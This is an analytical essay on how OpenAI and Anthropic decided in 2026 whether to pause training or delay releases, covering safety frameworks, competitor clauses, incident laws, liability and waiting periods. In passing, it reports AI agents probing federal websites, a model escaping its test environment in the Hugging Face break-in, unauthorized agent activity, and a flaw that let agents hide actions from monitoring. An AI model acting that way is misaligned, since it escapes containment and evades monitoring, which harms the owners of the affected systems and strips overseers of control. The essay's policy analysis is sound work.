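Political pressure was strong in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes demands from lawmakers and technology experts for a slower pace. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several cases in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. But if the pause began on September 20, it was already five days old when OpenAI announced it, so the public reaction to that disclosure can't have caused it. OpenAI may, however, have known what it would soon have to disclose.

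The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra also came at a convenient time, a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House. OpenAI did not entirely choose the timing, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Trump also opposed slowing down, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so a company that wanted only to please him would have had little reason to stop. Altman may have had a wider audience in mind. In mid-September, he said that putting more emphasis on safety would have a cost but was worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

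Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious incident just before a listing could be very expensive, but investors also want growth. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was over $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about disaster. The planned listings may have made both companies more careful about bad news, but they can't explain why only one of them paused in August.

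A shortage of computing power may have made it easier for OpenAI to wait without being the reason it waited. Siddiqui described OpenAI's safety slowdown and its freeze on expensive subscriptions together as a "double-pause". Pausing a training run could free computers for customers, and a company short of capacity might withhold a large new model while releasing a cheaper one, as OpenAI did with Sol. However, OpenAI had begun its first slowdown weeks before Astra's launch brought the surge in demand. The September pause also covered evaluations, which would be an odd thing to stop just to save capacity, and the new monitoring itself needed a good deal of computing power.

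A large lead also makes it easier for a company to wait. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when it can see a rival close behind. Anthropic was earning much more than OpenAI by the summer, and by November it could comfortably postpone a training run whose product would not go on sale for months. Its lead might explain that decision, but OpenAI paused while it was behind in revenue. Anthropic also had its lead in August, when it saw no need for a pause.

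Liu quotes online commenters who called the August pause marketing, or wondered whether "safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would have trouble telling a safety pause from such an excuse. But the security problems were real. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed everything affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings.

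No account describes how any of these decisions affected the pay or promotion of the people who made them, so the cases are not evidence for or against the influence of personal incentives.

### How much the companies gave up

OpenAI maintains that its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It says so in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published with the company on November 30. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

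Both statements are plausible, but neither includes an amount, and both appear in essays that argue for industry-wide rules. A company that wants such rules has a reason to stress how much it loses by acting alone, an argument that *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. The October sales figures are too ambiguous to show whether OpenAI lost customers by withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra.

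Amodei also describes a private benefit of caution. Many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. This makes rivals more interested in copying it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the most careful company is also the leader. If he is right, better hiring offsets part of the revenue Anthropic loses by waiting. His argument also gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, which speeds up the race it wants to slow. Amodei acknowledges this tension.

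The delays were short. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, and neither stopped all of its training, though its largest planned run waited longer. A better Astra arrived at most several weeks late, and Anthropic's postponement was for a month or more. A gatekeeper who accepts a few weeks of delay for a problem that engineers can fix may still refuse a year of delay for one they don't understand. The 2026 cases provide no evidence about the second decision because no company has publicly faced it.

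Critics disagree about the value of such short delays. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause. He wants governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems immediately. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a good sign. She thinks a slower pace should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that the number of days matters less. An 11-day pause could be long enough by that criterion, but only someone who can check the repairs would know whether it was.

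### Models that stay inside the company

Many people inside the companies now doubt that a few weeks of repairs will be enough. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than anything the companies sold, and they had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

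These doubts are rare evidence of what staff privately expect, which a test for bias needs. If a company later releases one of these models without solving the problem, it will be hard to argue that nobody there foresaw the harm. The externality, rivalry or a personal reward would then be more likely explanations than ignorance, unless the gatekeepers disagreed with their staff. But "many" is imprecise, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a journalist. The models had also not been released, so the release gates were still holding them back at that point.

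Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this would lose sales but keep much of the benefit. In early September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days' worth of research output for every day its human researchers worked. A company could therefore withhold its best model and still use it to build the next one, perhaps faster than a rival that has to use its computers to serve customers.

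Withholding a model from release would protect outsiders from customers who misuse it, but not from the model itself. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Such delays would do little to stop an agent from escaping during development.

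## What company safety rules say about competitors

Both companies' safety frameworks allow them to accept more risk in response to a rival's actions. A rival's release makes waiting more expensive, because customers may leave. It can also make waiting less useful, because an attacker whom one company turns away may use the rival's model instead. In the earlier notation, *C* rises and *r* falls. The frameworks discuss this second effect as marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. The effect would matter even to a gatekeeper who cared only about the public, but a company afraid of losing customers also has a reason to exaggerate it.

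### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, did not address competitors. The April 2025 version added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

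Outsiders can easily check only the announcement. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also allows large reductions in safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could let its own fall to 25% and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the framework does not define how large an increase would be meaningful.

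The clause is apparently still in effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It announced a rewrite on August 18 but applied the existing framework to Astra two weeks later. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described new training rules as a work in progress. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, none of which is a new Preparedness Framework.

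OpenAI rewrote its rules because of its own models, not its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. His explanation is unusually direct evidence of misjudgment, in a case where the harm also hurt OpenAI. It also exposes a weakness in any framework that matches safeguards to estimated capabilities, because a company that underestimates a model will choose safeguards that are too weak.

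### Six companies that compare themselves with rivals

Other organizations besides OpenAI allow for such comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of thirteen organizations with safety frameworks did so. Their terms varied considerably as of October 2025.

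| Company | How a rival's model could matter in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | It might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| **OpenAI** | It could adjust its safeguards on the conditions described above. |
| **Google DeepMind** | It might lower its security if its model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
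| **Meta** | It counted a model as critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model. |
| **Microsoft** | It considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| **Amazon** | It considered how much a model helped beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. |

Read literally, Meta's definition has the odd consequence that if two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is critical. An attacker could use either one, so neither is necessary for the attack.

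Before lowering its safeguards, a company has to judge a rival's capabilities, the rival's safeguards and the effect on total risk. Williams and colleagues think it can easily get each of these wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A company that can't settle this for its own model will have more trouble with a rival's, because the rival may keep some of its safeguards secret and publish test results that make its model look more capable than it is.

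Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. Weaker safeguards leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the careless company's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. An attacker who does not know which model is the most dangerous may try the most famous one. A second careless company also exposes more people to accidents, such as bad health advice. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, having both nearly doubles the risk.

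Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The comparison is fair for accidents, since a crash on one airline doesn't protect passengers on another. It is less fair for misuse, since an attacker can switch to another AI supplier.

### How small increases add up

Repeated decisions of this kind can leave every company with weaker safeguards. As an invented example, suppose six companies have equally capable models, each with a 0.2% chance of causing severe harm in a year, for a total of about 1.2%. If one company then drops most of its safeguards, its own risk rises to 2% and the total rises to 3%.

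Each of the other five companies now considers cheaper safeguards that would double its own risk to 0.4%. The first to switch raises the total risk from 3% to 3.2%, an increase of less than 7%, and is still five times as safe as the careless company. It announces the change and argues that the increase is not meaningful. This argument gets easier for each company that follows, because the same 0.2-point increase is a smaller share of a growing total. The fifth raises the total from 3.8% to 4%, an increase of about 5%. Together the five have added one percentage point, and they could all repeat the process starting from 4%.

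If the harm would cost $50 billion, each switch to cheaper safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, or $100 million in expected damage. If the switch saves the company $40 million, society loses $60 million overall, and it would lose just as much if the careless company did not exist. Comparing the increase with the careless company's 2% risk makes it look small but does not reduce the damage.

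Companies have a better argument for weakening their safeguards when the risks overlap. If nine out of ten people who would misuse one of the five models can already misuse the careless company's, each switch to weaker safeguards adds only $10 million in expected damage and is worth making. But if the careless company later repairs its model, each of the five can point to four others with weak safeguards. The first to restore its safeguards would achieve little, although the public would benefit if all five did.

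### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, which meant pausing if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards at the same time.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected its danger thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but those results were also unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

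Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for future models on its own. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. In a statement to Business Insider, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

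Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the version of the policy that took effect on July 8, Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations:

- **It has a clear lead.** Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant.
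- **Its rivals are careful.** If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to release is greatest in the race models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and needed five months to make a model safe, it would have promised to delay for only about three. The promise about careful rivals resembles the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, and depends just as much on knowing what others are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

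The two promises also cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the overall rate of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count a model as highly capable merely because progress would have been much slower without AI, reasoning that a steady trend is no sign of runaway acceleration. The distinction is sensible, but it lets a company rely on AI for more and more of its research without triggering the promises. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

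Many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes some who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many expected the company to keep making some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, so a company that withdraws the promise then was never really bound by it. Anthropic writes that it could introduce its stricter safeguards of May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It gave up the commitment before reaching the levels at which compliance might have cost far more. The withdrawal is consistent with the externality, since a company that bears only part of the harm will keep a safety promise only while it is cheap. It is also consistent with a company honestly discovering that it could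 not do what it had promised.

According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer toward the Sirens when he hears them. The metaphor describes a strength of the old policy as well as a weakness. A fixed rule is useful to a company that expects to misjudge a risk once it can see the cost of waiting, but less useful if the danger differs from the one the company prepared for.

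Anthropic now says its earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did, but from October 2024 that policy contained the exception for careless rivals in the table above. The exception had fewer conditions than OpenAI's, because it did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival. The new version makes comparison with rivals a more routine part of the decision but requires more justification. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its rivals', the benefits of its models, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

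### When a lone pause helps

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would fall too far behind to do useful safety research or influence policy. It acknowledges that this situation has not arisen yet.

The argument applies better to misuse and to accidents among customers, because attackers and customers can switch to a rival's system. It applies less well to the danger that a company's own agents will break into other people's computers, because the company can remove that danger by stopping the agents, whatever its rivals do.

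Delaying a safer model can increase total harm if enough users turn to a more harmful rival. Suppose a company's new model would cause half as much harm per task as a rival's. If the company delays the model, the rival gets some of the work and the rest waits, so total harm rises only if the rival gets more than half. If the rival's model were just 25% more harmful than the company's, the rival would have to get more than 80%. Those shares seem unlikely for a delay of a few weeks, given how little the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed the usage of rival models, but a year's delay could be long enough to produce them.

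This argument also depends on the company being more careful than its rival. If five companies each keep going to prevent a less careful rival from taking the lead, at most one of them can be the most careful, and the other four give it a reason to hurry.

How rivals respond also matters, and Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ on this point. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause in August 2026, but this is weak evidence that companies never follow, because it is a single case and Anthropic may have thought its own problem was easier to fix. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* has since proposed common measurements and incident reports, which would help companies see whether others are holding back.

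Anthropic now expects some benefit from acting alone. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei explains that even the company's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one gives human researchers more time to study the new model. Amodei admits that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more he discusses in the same essay. The case against pausing alone is therefore a reasonable objection to promising a pause with no end date, but a poor reason to refuse a short one.

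### Vague thresholds and unclear vetoes

A promise to delay restrains a gatekeeper only if people can tell when it applies and who has to act on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* for SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

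All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic had something close to a dedicated risk executive. Seven scored zero on internal audits.

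Suppose staff estimate that a model has between a 0.1% and 2% chance of causing severe harm each year, and the company's framework prohibits "unacceptable" risk. A manager who wants to launch can cite the lower figure, and nobody can show that the manager has broken the rule. If the framework set a limit of 0.5%, the manager would at least have to argue that the true figure was below it. Managers can estimate the cost of delay from the launch date and sales forecast, so that cost can easily determine whether they launch when the framework sets no clear limit.

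OpenAI's safeguards have the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the standard for high-risk models very vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. But a vague rule does not always favor release. Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution and considered the added burden reasonable.

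The scores are a rough guide. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had helped develop the ideal framework used as the benchmark, and a different benchmark could change the ranking. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Low scores are also expected in a young field, but inexperience does not explain the whole gap. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51% overall. On governance, which includes decision rights, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies could also copy older industries most easily on governance, because deciding who may veto a launch does not require new testing methods.

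### What the documents leave out

A company can have strict rules and ignore them, or act more carefully than its rules demand. Anthropic postponed a training run in November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. Someone who had read only the policy revision would probably not have expected the delay.

Even a complete and honest disclosure to investors would leave out most of the cost of harm to outsiders. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the risks to its own business, which can include a late product, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. It has to describe harm to outsiders only so far as it expects to pay for that harm.

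Neither kind of document records how a gatekeeper reached a particular decision. A committee may have compared the evidence with a threshold, or it may have chosen a release date first and then looked for an interpretation of the threshold that allowed it. The published framework would be the same in both cases, and the published test results might be too.

Anthropic's risk reports could fill part of this gap. The company must use them to explain how it made any decisions since the last report to use certain new models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so some readers can compare the account with what they saw. But the company writes that account after the decision. If each committee member wrote down estimates before hearing the launch date, those would be better evidence of whether the date had changed anyone's mind.

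## Laws and procedures that bring harm costs into the decision

Written estimates can correct a gatekeeper who misjudges the harm, but they do little at a company that judges it correctly and expects outsiders to bear it, or that fears losing customers to a rival. In the earlier notation, incident reports and audits affect *e*, the gatekeeper's estimate of how much a delay reduces the risk. Fines and lawsuits raise *s*, the company's share of the harm, and an agreement among rivals to slow down lowers *C*, the company's cost of waiting. Other measures change who makes the release decision or what that person must know before making it.

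### Making harm easier to see

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, so a company that is slow to make that determination may also report later.

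An incident report records when a harm happened and which company was responsible. Most people will never read it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, according to a bill text that the law firm Sidley published. Secrecy is partly justified because a full account of how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker. But a company that reports only to officials has less reason to fear losing customers over the report.

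Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If an agent escapes but happens to cause no damage, the company may not have to report it. People in the near-miss experiments found near misses reassuring, but an outside agency might have asked how much of the outcome was luck.

There is no evidence yet that either law has changed a release decision. Leaders can also ignore a danger they know about. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

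Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. The value of these audits may depend on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors became more honest, and the factories polluted less. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor may similarly get a more favorable audit than it deserves.

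A yearly audit also comes too late for most releases. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who would check whether a company follows its own safety rules and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that American banks that got more attention from supervisors made safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

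Embedded evaluators could watch a release decision as it happens, but unlike bank supervisors, they have no legal powers, and a company that invited them can presumably ask them to leave. If they work beside the launch team every day, they may also come to share its view of the release date.

### Making the company pay

The New York attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. An amendment cut these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment also limited the strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

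In the invented example, a month's delay costs $200 million, or about $6.7 million a day. A $1 million fine is less than the cost of four hours' delay, and even the original $30 million would equal the cost of only four and a half days. If the company would pay $2.5 billion of a $50 billion harm, the month's delay breaks even when it reduces the risk of that harm by 8 percentage points. Adding the $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 7.997 points.

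IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the failures that trigger the fine, which include not publishing a required document, making a prohibited statement and not reporting an incident. The fine does not punish harm itself, so a company that releases a dangerous model but files the required documents and reports on time owes nothing under these provisions. A company that cared only about money might hide an incident if reporting it would delay a launch by a day, unless it feared the damage to its reputation if someone found out.

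Lawsuits can cost far more. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that RAISE gives injured people no new right to sue, but they can still sue under ordinary liability law, as families have done against Character.AI and OpenAI. No known release decision shows a company waiting because it feared a lawsuit. Proving that a chatbot caused a death is difficult, and people who each lost $100 seldom sue.

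Liability also fails when a harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company has $20 billion and a court holds it responsible for all of a $50 billion harm. It can pay only $20 billion, so a $200 million delay is worthwhile for the company only if it lowers the risk of the harm by at least 1 percentage point, while a reduction of 0.4 points is enough to justify the delay for society. If the harm were $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough for society, but the company would still need 1 point because it cannot lose more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore least adequate for the largest disasters. Even a company with a market value of a trillion dollars may be unable to pay for one, because much of that value consists of expected profits, which could disappear in the same disaster.

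Compulsory insurance can partly solve this problem, because a careless company then pays higher premiums before anything goes wrong. Judson Boomhower studied such a rule for Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Many of the smallest producers left the business, larger ones with better environmental records took over their production, and environmental damage fell. This is good evidence that making companies able to pay for the harm they cause changes how they behave. But AI insurers have no record of past catastrophes to base premiums on, and insurance policies limit how much they pay out.

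The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents and testimony from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News and Axios reported in October 2026. Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could change how the company designs its models. The inquiry is not known to have delayed a release. Consumer protection law is also better suited to helping customers a company has misled than strangers an attacker has harmed.

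Some proposals would reduce what companies pay. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or over property damage of at least $1 billion. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. A company that was only negligent could apparently avoid liability. The bill would therefore lower *s* for the harms that companies are least able to pay for.

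Amodei opposes shielding AI companies from liability. He wants them to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed every AI safety law, but he does not think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval on this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The strongest argument for a shield is that fear of unlimited damages could keep useful models from the public.

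### Slowing down together

If a rival also delays, a company keeps the customers it would otherwise have lost. In the invented example, $150 million of the $200 million delay cost goes to the rival, so a joint delay costs the company only $50 million. Its break-even falls from 8 percentage points to 2. That is still too high from society's point of view, because the company still pays only 5% of the cost of the harm.

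Many employees want this kind of arrangement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies. The signers urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

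A company can sincerely want rules that also bind its rivals, as the race models predict, or it can ask for rules because it expects not to get them. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports a warning from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Lobbying records would be better evidence of what the companies want than an open letter.

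The companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because American competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. To a customer, an agreement to delay every new model by three months looks much like a cartel. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Common safety standards are easier to defend than agreed release dates, because companies can still compete to meet them first.

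The government has so far supported only voluntary measures. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2 that created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks:

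- internal controls on a model's abilities and behavior
- an internal team that tests the controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the accord sets no common pace, so a company that delays a model has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. Trump called the accord "morally binding", whereas Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

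On November 30, OpenAI and Amodei each proposed rules for the whole industry. OpenAI wants limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each capability threshold that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model.

Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggests all companies use perplexity to tell when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is easy to compare, but two models with the same perplexity can differ in hacking ability if one has had more training as an agent, so OpenAI would also use other tests. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or what a company must do to pass the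 check.

Amodei outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed.

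Such thresholds may be hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* objects to a proposed federal framework because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or even hacking ability. The framework would leave a federal agency to work out how to do this with the companies whose models it would measure. It would also displace state laws, possibly before the federal rules were ready.

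Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a more basic objection, that the United States cannot pause because China will not. A joint delay also hurts users more than a delay by one company, because they can't switch to a rival's new model while they wait. Joint slowing therefore lowers the private cost of delay while raising the social cost. No industry-wide slowdown has happened, so the only evidence that one would change release decisions comes from models like Fudenberg and Koh's.

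### Who decides, and when

A government could also take over part of the decision. In June 2026, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the United States regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

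OpenAI asked Congress in September to require evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A bill described in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu) would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. That would help with a model running on the company's own computers, but not with stolen copies.

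Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well, and that officials could abuse the power to favor some companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects judgments to be disputed under any procedure, but still prefers government authority to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

The drug industry offers the clearest evidence that shifting the burden of proof affects decisions. Companies introduced far fewer new drugs after the 1962 law put that burden on them, although the law was not the only cause. An AI company doesn't have to wait for Congress to put the same burden on those who want to release a model, but it would run the same risk of withholding something useful.

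The people deciding whether to release a model should also set the acceptable test result before they see the actual one. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. Afterward, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The drop suggests that people tend to find success when they choose how to measure it after seeing the data, though other changes in medical research may explain part of the difference. The main objection is that a company may choose its limit badly, as Anthropic found when its test results were too ambiguous to compare with its danger thresholds.

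Waiting periods give people time to look for problems nobody anticipated. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successors, though staff can use the model for safety and security work during that time. The wait doesn't affect customers at first, because it applies to Anthropic's own researchers. In his legislative outline, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

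Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones.

| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| **60–90 days** | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |

These medians are very uncertain. The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The total delay can exceed one wait because the wait recurs with each new model.

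A delay that sets a company back significantly in the race may postpone dangerous capabilities only slightly. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure also leaves out the main purpose of the postponement, gaining time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

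Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. Staff might also treat the wait as a deadline, as at the FDA, and feel they must finish their checks by day 14. In Qi's race model, a mandatory wait can help if developers are free to improve the model in the meantime, and Anthropic's rule lets safety staff do so.

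Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, even though the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and Amodei's essay contained other news. But the rise gives executives some reason to doubt that a safety delay must hurt the share price.

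### A sample decision sheet

A company could combine several of these procedures on one page. The sheet below uses the invented example of a month's extra testing and adds a $60 million loss to users from waiting and a small possible harm to each of 10 million people.

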